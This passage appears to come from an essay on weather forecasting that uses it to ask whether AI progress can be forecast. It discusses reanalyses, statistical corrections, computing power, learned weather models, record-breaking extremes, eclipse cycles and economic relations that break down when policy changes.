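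Comparing the two frozen systems is an even better test, because both cover the decades since 1979. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, ran forecasts of the same past weather with each. The newer system had ten more years of development and a grid spacing of 31 kilometres instead of 80. Its forecasts reached up to one day further ahead at the same accuracy. They attribute the gain at short range mainly to better starting states, and at longer range also to the better model. ECMWF's staff had made these improvements to forecast the weather of their own time, but the same changes also improved forecasts of 1980s weather, as one would expect if the law is the same in both periods. This is the most direct support for the claim that improvements in weather forecasting keep their value.

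In the lower stratosphere, however, the 2016 version had a larger cold bias than the 2006 version, and Hersbach and colleagues found that its short forecasts fitted balloon measurements there less well. Fixed laws make it possible to keep earlier gains, but developers can still lose them while working on something else.

### Corrections that expire

Statistical corrections, such as the ecPoint rules that ECMWF recalibrates for each new model version, do not last. The best-known method for correcting a model's regular mistakes at particular places, model output statistics, goes back to a 1972 paper by Glahn and Lowry. In its simplest form, the forecaster collects a model's past forecasts *f* for a town and the temperatures *y* that followed, and fits a line

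*y* = *a* + *bf*

The line then corrects each new forecast. Suppose a model is regularly 2 degrees too warm in a certain valley, so the fitted correction subtracts 2 degrees. If developers then release a version that is only 1 degree too warm, the old correction makes the forecast 1 degree too cold, which is as far off as the new version would be without it. Although the atmosphere has stayed the same, the line describes how it relates to the old version of the model.

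To fit a new correction, forecasters need a record of the new version's mistakes, but none exists on the day of its release. They create one by running the new version on past weather. *Operational global reanalysis* (Hersbach, de Rosnay and colleagues, 2018) reports that ECMWF was making these hindcasts twice a week in 2018, each time covering the previous 20 years. *Use of ERA5 reanalysis to initialise re-forecasts proves beneficial* describes eleven forecasts per starting date, which makes 220 forecasts for each run.

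Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen, in *Reforecasts*, tested how much a long record of past forecasts helps. They took a 1998 version of the main American model, with a coarse grid of about 200 kilometres, and made 15 forecasts with it for every day since 1979. To predict rain in a region, they searched this archive for the past forecasts most similar to the current one and looked up how much rain had fallen on those dates. If two-thirds of the dates had more than 10 millimetres, they forecast a 67% chance of more than 10 millimetres.

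The British forecasters whom Richardson criticised had also searched for similar days, but they needed days when the weather itself matched. Hamill's group needed only similar rain forecasts for a small region, and 25 years contain plenty of those. The method also corrected local errors. It reduced the rainfall forecast at Medford, Oregon, which lies in the rain shadow of mountains that the model's smooth terrain left out, and increased the forecast near Mount Shasta, not far to the south.

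In the winters of 2002 and 2003, the corrected forecasts from the old model were much more skilful than those the American centre was then issuing from a model with a finer grid. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer model because, according to NOAA's *ESRL/PSD Reforecast Products*, its forecasts had not been statistically corrected. The length of the record mattered most for rare events. For light rain, three years of hindcasts did almost as well as 24, but for heavy rain the longer record was clearly better, because a short one contains few similar cases.

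Meteorologists can thus compute a new correction when an old one expires by running the new model on past weather, because the records still exist and are still valid. Forecasters of AI progress often rely on similar corrections, such as adding two years to whatever date a certain company promises. If the company changes its management or its methods, nobody can test how late the changed company's promises would have been over the past twenty years.

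### Computing power

Growing computing power is the most obvious rival explanation. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared the computing power of the American weather agency NOAA with the accuracy of its temperature forecasts. NOAA's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing accompanied a drop in error of about a third of a degree, so at that rate the whole improvement took roughly 300 million times as much computing. Computing power accounted for 73–94% of the variation in accuracy, depending on how far ahead the forecast reached.

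Those percentages do not prove that computing caused the improvement. Any two quantities that change steadily for forty-five years will correlate, and satellites also multiplied over the same period. Staff numbers did not, as NOAA had fewer employees in 2015 than in 1997. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on experiments instead. NOAA can run a model for longer than a real forecast would allow, measure how much the extra computing helps, and use the result to justify buying a bigger computer.

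Returns on computing power diminish steeply. Halving the distance between grid points in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much computing, so ECMWF's move from a 210-kilometre grid in 1979 to a 9-kilometre grid in 2016 would have taken some 13,000 times as much. Gros (2012), in *Pushing the complexity barrier*, studied the German weather service's scores and found that the error of one-day forecasts halved about every 10 years, while halving the error of seven-day forecasts takes about 40. Gros assumed that computing power doubles every year and a half, which makes the accuracy of one-day forecasts proportional to computing power raised to the power 1.5/10, or 0.15. Halving the one-day error therefore takes about 100 times as much computing, and halving the seven-day error takes about 100 million times as much. These figures understate the computing needed, because the calculation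 also attributes to computing the gains that came from better models and observations.

Computing power and fixed equations are compatible explanations. A finer grid helps because it brings the program closer to the true solution of correct equations. Without correct equations, a bigger computer may only produce a more detailed wrong answer. Thompson and colleagues also looked at four other fields, including one in which the problem changes.

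| Field | Gain from ten times as much computing | Variation explained by computing | Does the problem change over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, three days ahead | Error falls by 0.33 °F | 94% | No |
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | No, the rules are fixed |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | No, the rules are fixed |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | No |
| Oil exploration at BP | Success rate of drilling rises by 43 percentage points | 85%, after removing the time trend | Yes, the easy sites run out |

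With the same amount of computing, BP's success rate fell by about 14 percentage points a year. The company would have needed to multiply its computing by ten roughly every three years to keep its success rate from falling. The physics of the seismic waves used to look for oil did not change, but the remaining sites became harder to explore. The exact rates deserve little trust because they come from one company; the data for three others were too sparse or unreliable. Still, they illustrate how a field can improve its methods for decades without its results improving to match.

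### Satellites and daily checking

Satellites greatly improved forecasts in the southern hemisphere, where oceans leave little room for weather stations. ERA5 uses about 17,000 observations a day for 1940 and 25 million for 2022, according to *The ERA5 global reanalysis from 1940 to 2022*. Hersbach (2023) shows in *The ERA5 reanalysis* that ERA5's southern forecasts are much less skillful for the years before 1979, when global satellite soundings began. ERA5 uses the same forecasting system throughout, so the difference cannot be due to better models.

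Part of the south's catch-up came from learning to make better use of the same satellite measurements. In the early 1980s, when the new soundings were already available, three-day forecasts for the south were only a little better than five-day forecasts for the north. By 2001 the two hemispheres were almost level, and Simmons and Hollingsworth found that the south had gained a full day of range in three years. Kistler, Kalnay and colleagues (1999) report that the main sounding instrument stayed in use with little change from 1979 until a better one arrived in 1998. Before then, centres had changed how they used it. In October 1996, the American centre began feeding in the radiation that the satellites measured, instead of temperatures that another office had calculated from it.

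Daily checking, a third explanation, does not easily account for the steady gains, because forecasters could already check their forecasts daily during the sixty years before 1950, when forecasts barely improved. Once the telegraph spread in the nineteenth century, they could collect observations from distant places on the same day, draw a map and find out the next morning whether they had been right.

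It is hard to say precisely how good those forecasts were, because few people scored them consistently. The American record that Gros uses for a long-range view begins only in 1955 and covers 36-hour forecasts, scored by their errors in the pressure gradient (how steeply pressure changes across the map). In 1954 American meteorologists chose a score that they would count as perfect, and three-day forecasts have since reached it. The early computers did not transform the results at once. Kalnay, Lord and McPherson (1998), in *Maturity of Operational Numerical Weather Prediction*, recall that even a two-day forecast was rather poor in the 1960s.

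A shortage of observations was only part of the problem before computers. *ERA5 reanalysis now available from 1940* (Hersbach, 2023) describes how the frozen 2016 system reconstructed a severe storm that struck Portugal and Spain in 1941 from pressure readings and winds at sea, without upper-air measurements. The northern hemisphere's observations were already good enough to give a fair picture of the weather over large regions. However, a reconstruction can use observations made after its starting time, and many that never reached the forecasters of the day. Even so, the record suggests that forecasters who checked their work every morning made little progress because they had no practical way to calculate what came next.

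Checking forecasts became much more useful once forecasters could calculate them, because a developer could change one formula and see the effect. Even now, judging a new version by its real forecasts is slow. ECMWF's *Forecast performance in 2020* notes that the full benefit shows up in the headline scores only after 12 months, because these are averages over a year. Trials on past weather take less time.

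Seasonal forecasts are a rough test of how much fast feedback matters. They use the same physics as daily forecasts, but forecasters see only one winter a year. Outside the tropics, the skill of seasonal forecasts has not clearly improved at the steady pace of daily ones. Slow feedback may be one cause. Another is that after a few weeks, chaos makes the starting state of little use for predicting the weather, so less of it is predictable.

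### Earthquakes

The physics of earthquakes is fixed, but seismologists cannot measure the starting state, so they cannot complete the first step of Bjerknes's plan. To calculate when a fault will slip, they would need to know the stress and friction along it, often ten kilometres or more underground. Instruments at the surface record tremors and slow ground movements, but they cannot measure the stress at depth.

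The best-known attempt at earthquake prediction took place at Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. In 1985 the US Geological Survey announced that the next was 95% likely to come before 1993, and scientists installed many instruments in the area. The earthquake came in September 2004. The instruments recorded it in detail but gave no clear warning.

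The comparison is imperfect because seismologists are also less sure of their equations. Their formulas for friction come largely from laboratory tests on small rock samples, and may not hold for a fault many kilometres long. They also get little feedback. In the 22 years between two typical Parkfield earthquakes, a weather centre can check about 8,000 daily forecasts. Even if someone discovered a law of AI progress, forecasters would also not fully know the starting state, because companies keep many of their training budgets and unreleased systems secret.

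Seismologists do have real skill with aftershocks. In 1894 the Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori found that their number falls off in a regular way, which later researchers wrote as

*n*(*t*) = *K* / (*c* + *t*)^*p*

where *n* is the number of aftershocks per day, *t* the time since the main shock, and *K*, *c* and *p* are fitted numbers, with *p* usually close to 1. Ten days after a large earthquake, aftershocks are therefore roughly a tenth as frequent as after one day. Omori obtained the rule by counting aftershocks, without any equation for how a fault breaks.

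## Weather models that learn from data instead of solving the equations

A learned weather model is a neural network that forecasts from patterns in past weather data without solving the governing equations. Learned models now beat physics-based ones on most standard scores. The laws governing the atmosphere are both known and fixed, and learned models help to separate the benefits of these two properties. If a network can forecast well from examples alone, fixed laws may be enough, even when forecasters don't know them. In that case, the lack of equations for AI progress would matter less than whether the regularities forecasters rely on will last.

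### Searching the past for a match

The simplest way to forecast without governing equations is the analogue method, which looks for a past day that matches the present one. Richardson distrusted this method. Hosni and Vulpiani point out that it assumes similar states are followed by similar states, and that a system will keep behaving as it has before.

For weather a few days ahead, both assumptions are reasonable. The difficulty is finding the match. Suppose that the state consists of *D* quantities that vary independently, and that a match has to agree on each of them to within a fraction *ε* of its range. A random past day agrees on one quantity with a probability of about *ε*, and on all of them with a probability of about *ε*^*D*. By a theorem of the mathematician Mark Kac, the average wait for a match is the inverse of that probability, (1/*ε*)^*D*. For *ε* = 0.05 and *D* = 10, this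 gives

(1/0.05)^10 = 20^10 ≈ 10^13 days

or about 28 billion years, twice the age of the universe. Every further quantity multiplies the wait by 20. With only three quantities it would be 8,000 days, or 22 years, which is within the reach of a patient observer.

The atmosphere has far more than ten independent quantities. In the 1960s Lorenz compared five years of twice-daily maps of the northern hemisphere and found no good matches. A later estimate was that finding one would take about 10^30 years of records. *The prediction of future from the past* attributes this difficulty mostly to the number of independent quantities, and less to chaos. Hosni and Vulpiani note that tides are chaotic, yet people predict them well from old records because only a few quantities matter.

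In 2017, Hosni and Vulpiani concluded that a forecaster without a theory has little to work with except analogues (past weather states similar to the present one), and that data alone would not produce good weather forecasts. Their arithmetic is still correct, but their conclusion no longer holds because neural networks use past data differently.

### Learning the step from one state to the next

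A learned weather model estimates how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, whatever its current state. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the usual form as

*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *f*(*x*(*t*), *x*(*t* − Δ*t*), …; *θ*)

where *x* is the weather at every grid point, Δ*t* is a step of typically 6 to 24 hours, *f* is the network's estimate of the change, and *θ* stands for its adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds the network a past state from a reanalysis, compares the output with the reanalysis one step later, and adjusts *θ* to reduce the error. It repeats this over about forty years of weather. To forecast ten days ahead in six-hour steps, it applies the finished network 40 times, each time using the last output as the next input.

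This is close to Bjerknes's prognostic step, with *f* in place of the laws of motion. The method depends on the rule staying the same from the training years through the day of the forecast, but nobody needs to be able to write the rule down.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses why forty years of data are enough for a neural network when the analogue method would need 10^30 years. One reason is that a network fits a smooth function through all its examples. Someone who has timed balls falling from one, two and four metres can estimate the time from three metres, and a network can similarly handle a day unlike any in its records. Networks can also apply what they learn from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere, so every day of global data contains many examples.

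A more surprising reason is that the training data are incomplete. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on a small artificial system devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design on different selections of the data. The networks that received every variable at every time step behaved most like the original system, but their errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times as large as those of networks that received only the slow variables at longer intervals. Small, fast processes amplify errors most quickly. A network trained without data on them can still learn their average effect on the slow variables while avoiding that error growth.

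They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei that comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days when run repeatedly, and the one-hour version for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, and each step adds an error.

Charney had also improved forecasts by leaving out fast motions, but he chose what to remove from the full equations. The networks arrive at a smoother rule because of the data they receive. This rule differs from the real one. In the atmosphere, and in physics-based models, even a minute disturbance grows very fast at first. This "butterfly effect" is missing from the learned models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues examined. They also trained a network to run backwards, and it reconstructed past weather with useful accuracy for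 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. Physics-based equations break down almost at once when a computer runs them backwards, because friction and mixing cannot be undone.

A model can therefore forecast well without having recovered the governing equations, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to forecast AI progress from unexplained regularities. But the networks learned from forty years of six-hourly data, which contain about 58,000 states of the whole globe, all produced by the same physical laws. AI has only one history, and most of the useful measurements of it cover a decade or two.

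### The physics behind the training data

Weather forecasters still need the equations. Beucler and colleagues warn that progress in learned models "should not be mistaken for independence from dynamical modeling", meaning physics-based modelling. The best learned models train on reanalyses, which depend on a physics-based model, and their forecasts generally start from states that weather centres estimate with such a model. Researchers also often use a reanalysis to score the forecasts. If physics-based models got worse, the learned models' training data and starting states would too.

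Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026) at the British Met Office make the same point in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate*. They write that most learned models indirectly blend data science with physics, because their training data "encapsulate decades of physically consistent simulations". This suggests that forecasters can produce a forecast without using the equations, but someone had to use them earlier to make the training data.

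A stricter test is to remove the physics-based model from the data as well. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, did this with ObsCast, a system developed mainly at Microsoft. Its first part estimates current conditions across a region from satellite images, radar and weather stations. The developers trained it by hiding one station's reading at a time and having the network reconstruct it from the surroundings. The trained network then produced a history of gridded weather maps, which replaced a reanalysis. The second part learned from those maps to forecast up to 18 hours ahead, using the previous six hours of observations, including some from weather balloons and from satellites covering a wider area.

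Zhao and colleagues trained the American version of ObsCast on data from 2018 to 2022 and tested it on the first three days of each month of 2023. They compared it with the American weather agency's detailed regional model, HRRR, and with the global models of the American agency and ECMWF. ObsCast had the lowest errors in temperature, humidity and wind near the ground at every forecast range up to 18 hours when measured against its own maps. This comparison favours ObsCast, but checking the forecasts against weather station measurements gave nearly the same result, even at about 800 stations the developers had kept out of the training data.

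At the stations, however, HRRR's temperature forecasts were slightly better than ObsCast's beyond 14 hours. ObsCast was also clearly worse along the Canadian border at longer ranges, because it has no continuous information about weather arriving from outside the region. Its advantage in forecasting rain lasted four to eight hours. A European version also did well, but when Zhao and colleagues scored it at stations, it fell slightly behind ECMWF's model on temperature and dew point in the last few hours of the forecast.

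Part of ObsCast's lead probably comes from correcting regular local errors. It was trained directly on station readings, while the physics-based forecasts in the comparison were raw model output interpolated to the stations. Weather services normally correct such output statistically before they publish a forecast, and the corrected forecasts would have been harder to beat.

ObsCast still shows that a network can learn useful rules of weather from measurements alone, though it is less clear how far this goes. The system covers only land, predicts only conditions near the ground, and stops at 18 hours, well short of the three-to-ten-day range in which forecasts have gained a day per decade. Its advantage also shrinks at longer ranges. Its designers knew some meteorology, which presumably helped them decide what to measure and how wide an area to include.

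Global systems that use only observations are at an earlier stage. The best known is ECMWF's GraphDOP. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP (2025)* explains that it combines satellite and ground measurements into an internal summary of the atmosphere, moves that summary forward in time, and converts the result into predicted measurements, even for places without instruments. *OCELOT (2026)* describes a newer system that makes short-range forecasts in the same way, and *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting (2026)* addresses how such a system can represent uncertainty in a starting state it constructed itself. According to Zhao and colleagues, forecasts from observation-only systems before ObsCast were still significantly worse than those of operational physics-based models, and much coarser, with grid points typically about 100 kilometres apart.

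Other global systems combine both kinds of data:

| System | Training data | Starting state | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, Pangu-Weather | Reanalysis, in GraphCast's case also ECMWF data | Estimated with a physics-based model | Global |
| WeatherNext 3 | Reanalysis, ECMWF data, satellite images, station readings | Estimated with a physics-based model, plus recent satellite images | Global, 15 days |
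| FuXiWeather2 | Observations and reanalysis | Estimated by the network from observations | Global |
| GraphDOP, OCELOT | Observations | Observations | Global |
| ObsCast | Observations | Observations | Land in the United States and Europe, 18 hours |

*FuXiWeather2 (2026)* explains that keeping the reanalysis in training holds the network to physically consistent states while the observations correct its errors. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, describe the model of the same name, which Google DeepMind runs operationally. They found strong biases in places with few weather stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas, and largely removed them by inventing stations there and filling in their readings from ERA5 and ECMWF's data.

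An upgrade to ECMWF's model in May 2026 changed the data from which WeatherNext 3 starts its forecasts, so Rasp and colleagues also trained WeatherNext 3 on several months of test data from the new version. A learned model can become outdated even when the atmosphere stays the same, as can the statistical corrections that meteorologists recalculate for each new model version.

Systems that use only observations would avoid this problem, but Shipway and colleagues point out that such systems would be vulnerable to interruptions in the observing network and changes in its instruments. The rule these systems learn would connect one set of measurements to another, so it could become less accurate when engineers replace a satellite.

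### Starting from a different climate

Users of a physics-based model can update outside conditions such as the carbon dioxide level, but most learned weather models have no input for carbon dioxide. They learn a single rule that combines the physical laws with the conditions of the training years, so they could fail in a warmer world.

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-Based Weather Forecasts in a Changing Climate*, tested this with three models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather, and AIFS from ECMWF. All had learned from the decades since 1979. Rackow and colleagues ran a ten-day forecast from every day of three different years. They used 1955 as a stand-in for the pre-industrial climate and 2023 for the present one. For the future they took 2049 from a physics-based climate simulation, in which the world was 2.9 K warmer than before industrialisation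 and about 1.5 K warmer than in 2023. (A kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius.)

The models remained skilful in all three climates, and their typical temperature errors were about as large in 2049 as in 2023. The models had evidently learned more than a summary of recent weather. Rackow and colleagues suggest that weather dynamics over a few days differ little between a colder and a warmer world.

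In the 2049 forecasts, however, the average global temperature drifted down by 0.04 K a day in AIFS and 0.07 K a day in Pangu-Weather, or 0.4 and 0.7 K over ten days, towards the cooler climate of the training data. Pangu-Weather cooled by 0.03 K a day even in 2023, so only about half of its 2049 drift is due to the warmer climate. GraphCast's global average stayed level only because cooling over land offset warming over the tropical oceans. In the 1955 forecasts, AIFS and GraphCast warmed by about 0.3 K.

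Some of the cooling occurred because the models do not represent sea ice. All three cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost much of its ice, and returned to temperatures that matched the ice cover of the past.

The 2049 test is limited by the lack of observations from that year, so Rackow and colleagues had to score the networks against the simulation itself. That simulation uses ECMWF's atmospheric model, and developers had adjusted both AIFS and GraphCast with ECMWF data. Rackow and colleagues suspect that this helped AIFS in the first two days, when its errors were even lower than in 2023.

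Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, looked for the same problem in real weather. They examined land temperatures forecast by Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet for the northern winters from 2020 to 2025. Both models were trained on data centred on the late 1990s. The models' forecasts were too cold, and on average resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier. FourCastNet was 0.35 K too cold two days ahead and 0.45 K too cold nine days ahead. The hottest tenth of its nine-day forecasts was 0.91 K too cold, while the coldest tenth had almost no bias. The training data contained two to three times as many examples of today's cold extremes as of today's hot ones.

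The evidence for a pull towards an older climate is weaker for Pangu-Weather. Its forecasts were 0.26 K too cold after two days but only 0.07 K too cold after nine, whereas a steady pull should make the bias grow with time. Landsberg and Barnes compared the forecasts with ERA5, but the forecasts had started from American estimates of the weather, and differences between the two datasets may have caused some of the early bias.

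Adding carbon dioxide as an input did not fix the problem. Landsberg and Barnes also tested ACE2, a learned climate model that receives the carbon dioxide concentration, on the years 1996 to 2010. Its winters were 0.35 K too cold and again resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. A network that receives the right input can still have too few examples to learn that input's effect.

These biases are tolerable in a ten-day forecast because the climate changes slowly and developers can retrain a model on recent years. Google DeepMind trained the working version of WeatherNext 3 on data up to the end of June 2026. Retraining works only if conditions change slowly enough for developers to collect examples of the new conditions before the forecasts go badly wrong.

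### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather tests whether learned models can do more than interpolate between past examples. The governing equations still apply when a day is hotter than any on record, but a network's training data may include nothing that hot.

Early in 2026, the evidence seemed to favour physics-based models. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes the first global assessment of how well learned models forecast record-breaking weather, by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues. Zhang's group listed the record heat, cold and wind for each place between 1979 and 2017, then tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on later events that broke those records. They compared the networks with ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated their size, and the errors grew with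 the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang's group took this as evidence of a structural limit on learned models.

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues reported the opposite for heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They tested two learned ensemble models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They counted a record as missed if the temperature exceeded every forecast in the ensemble. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts reached, the physics-based ensemble missed 39–45% of records, WeatherNext 2 missed 9–17%, and WeatherGen missed 11–21%.

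The two studies reached conflicting results largely because they tested different kinds of forecast. The networks in Zhang's study each produced a single forecast, and their developers had trained them to minimise the average error. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature has a 30% chance of being 41 degrees and a 70% chance of being 36, and that the record is 40. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 37.5 degrees. Even a network that minimised this error perfectly would therefore never predict a record on such days, although one occurs on 30% of them. When one did occur, the forecast would be 3.5 degrees too low. ECMWF's single forecast can be 41 because it is one possible course of the weather, not an average. An ensemble avoids the problem because about 30% of its forecasts can be 41 degrees.

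The results also depend on which days are scored. Zhang's group measured the size of the errors only on days when a record was broken. This ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who predicted extreme heat too often could score well. Wessel and colleagues used all days for their main scores. One of these, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record was broken and 0 if not. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of a record that doesn't occur gets a penalty of 0.81.

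In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed how much this choice can change the result. Zhang had also led the original study. They applied several scores to the same single forecasts from 2022, made by three learned models and ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The physics-based model tended to win when only record days counted. The learned models generally won on scores that covered all days but gave extremes more weight. The learned models' errors were mostly missed records, and the physics-based model's were mostly false alarms.

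The alternative scores are also biased. Biegert and colleagues calculate that one of them penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, which favours cautious models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events (2026)* tries to avoid this bias by applying the same statistical correction to every model before scoring it. After the correction, learned models usually gave more informative forecasts than physics-based ones, including at record-breaking levels. Networks that seemed unable to predict records therefore had much of the information they needed, but their raw output understated it.

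Wessel's figures for missed records also exaggerate the advantage of the learned models. The raw physics-based ensemble missed more records because its forecasts were too close together. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, its misses fell to 9–16%, about the same as the learned models'. The learned models still led on the Brier score. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw ensemble by 24%, WeatherGen by 21% and the corrected ensemble by 14%.

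The list of records depends on the dataset. Wessel and colleagues scored the models mainly against ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, which contained 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. The networks lost much of their lead, and sometimes fell behind, when scored against ERA5. They led again, but by less, when scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither network had trained directly. The networks missed 50–52% of station records, and the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%.

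Wessel and colleagues covered one variable in one year, 2022. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind for the same year. For heat, the learned models' lead over the physics-based ensemble was larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted very large records too often. For strong wind, their lead was smaller for larger records and at longer forecast ranges.

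Tropical cyclones show a similar split. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one. The best network was FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. For 41 storms in 2025, it forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble in about 90% of cases. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately, but underestimated their speed at short and medium range. ERA5, which supplied most of its training data, also underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Further training on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger winds, did not remove the bias.

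The evidence now favours learned models for forecasting record heat and the paths of cyclones, but not the strength of the most violent winds. It does not prove that these models can extrapolate without limit, because a temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and global training data includes plenty of examples from Madrid. Forecasters of AI progress have no comparable examples for a level of ability that no AI system has reached before.

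### Eclipse cycles before Newton

Long before computers, people used a fixed regularity without knowing the law behind it. Babylonian astronomers kept dated records of eclipses from about the eighth century BC, and within a few centuries they were predicting new ones from a cycle now called the saros, though they had no theory of gravity.

A lunar eclipse happens when the Moon is full while it is also close to one of the two points where its path crosses the Sun's path in the sky. Full moons recur every 29.5306 days on average, and the Moon returns to the same crossing point every 27.2122 days. The two cycles nearly coincide after about 18 years and 11 days:

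223 × 29.5306 ≈ 6,585.32 days

242 × 27.2122 ≈ 6,585.35 days

The Moon's distance from the Earth, which varies over a third cycle, is then also almost the same as before. Another eclipse is therefore likely after this interval. This is forecasting by analogue, and it works because an eclipse depends on only a few quantities, so a good match occurs within a lifetime.

The method had limits that its users could discover only by experience. The cycle is about a third of a day longer than a whole number of days, so by the next eclipse the Earth has made an extra third of a turn, and a different part of the world faces the Moon. This matters most for solar eclipses, which are visible only from a small area. The two cycles also do not match exactly, and the error builds up slowly until a series of eclipses ends after roughly 1,200 to 1,500 years.

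Later astronomers made better predictions with geometrical models of the Moon's motion, still without a law of gravity, which Newton published in 1687. In 1715 Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the path of the Moon's shadow across England, and the time of the eclipse to within about four minutes. The law allowed astronomers to calculate how the Sun disturbs the Moon's orbit, and so to explain why the old cycles worked and how they would eventually fail. The Babylonians could not have told from their cycle that the Moon's orbit was about to change, but it changed too slowly for this to matter.

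## What happens to forecast skill when the relations change

Economists have no regularity as dependable as the Babylonians' eclipse cycle. Since the 1960s they have regularly published forecasts of growth and inflation while governments, oil prices and people's habits changed. Their record is some of the best evidence on what happens to forecast skill when the relations behind the forecasts change.

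### A car on a flat, dry road

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, used a car to illustrate the problem. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can measure how its top speed depends on the throttle. The relation may be very accurate, and it is all a driver needs to hold a chosen speed. But it doesn't explain how the car works, and it can fail as soon as any part of the car changes. Haavelmo wrote that such a relation has little autonomy, a term he took from his teacher Ragnar Frisch for how far a relation continues to hold when other parts of the system change. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have a great deal of autonomy, because they hold for one part of the car whatever happens to the rest.

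A simplified calculation shows where the weakness comes from. Suppose that the engine pushes the car with a force *ka*, where *a* is the throttle opening, and that the air resists with a force *cv*², where *v* is the speed. The car stops accelerating when the two forces are equal, so its top speed is

*v* = √(*ka*/*c*)

The test driver measures only the combination *k*/*c*. A roof box that raises *c* by 21% lowers the top speed by about 9% at every throttle setting, which makes the driver's whole table wrong. An engineer who knows the two forces separately only has to change *c*. Haavelmo pointed out that a relation derived by combining others is usually less autonomous than they are, and never more so.

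How long a relation has held is a poor guide to its autonomy, because that depends on which changes happened to occur, while autonomy also concerns changes that could occur but never have. The slope of the road has no effect in the driver's data because the road was flat, so anyone who looks only at the data will leave slope out. Haavelmo thought economists often made this mistake. They found simpler relations in their data than theory had led them to expect, discarded the parts of the theory that seemed useless, and then could not explain what happened the next time a relation broke down. Statistics cannot show which relations are autonomous. Finding them takes knowledge of the mechanism, and Haavelmo called the search an art.

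Autonomy is a matter of degree. In a weather model, the gas law has a lot of it, a fitted formula for convection has less, and a temperature correction for one valley has very little.

### Lucas and the Phillips curve

Economic relations also change because people adapt to the rules they live under. Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that a change of policy changes the equations of an economic model. Those equations describe what people and firms decide to do, and the decisions depend on what they expect, including what they expect the government to do.

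One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his version, firms see the price of their own product at once but can only guess at the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each firm partly mistakes this for stronger demand for its own product, and produces more. In simplified form,

output above trend = *s* × (inflation − expected inflation)

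Suppose that *s* is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then lifts output 1% above its trend. An economist who plots many such years will find a stable trade-off between inflation and output. But if the government relies on this trade-off and runs 4% inflation every year, it gets the extra output only until people expect 4%. Output then returns to its trend, while inflation stays at 4%.

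Policy can also change the slope. In Lucas's model, *s* is proportional to *τ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²), where *τ*² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and *σ*² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. If erratic policy then triples *σ*², the fraction falls to one quarter, because a firm that sees its price rise has more reason to suspect general inflation.

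Lucas compared an investment tax credit that firms expect to be permanent with one they expect to end after a year. In the extreme case, the temporary credit had about seven times as much effect, because firms rushed to use it. A relation fitted under one kind of credit would be useless for forecasting the effect of the other.

Lucas aimed this argument at economists who used models to compare policies. He largely exempted short-term forecasting, which he thought was good and likely to improve, because forecasters in practice did not assume their equations would stay fixed. They rarely used data from before 1947 and refitted their models often. When an equation's errors had been in the same direction for several quarters, they shifted its constant by the average error.

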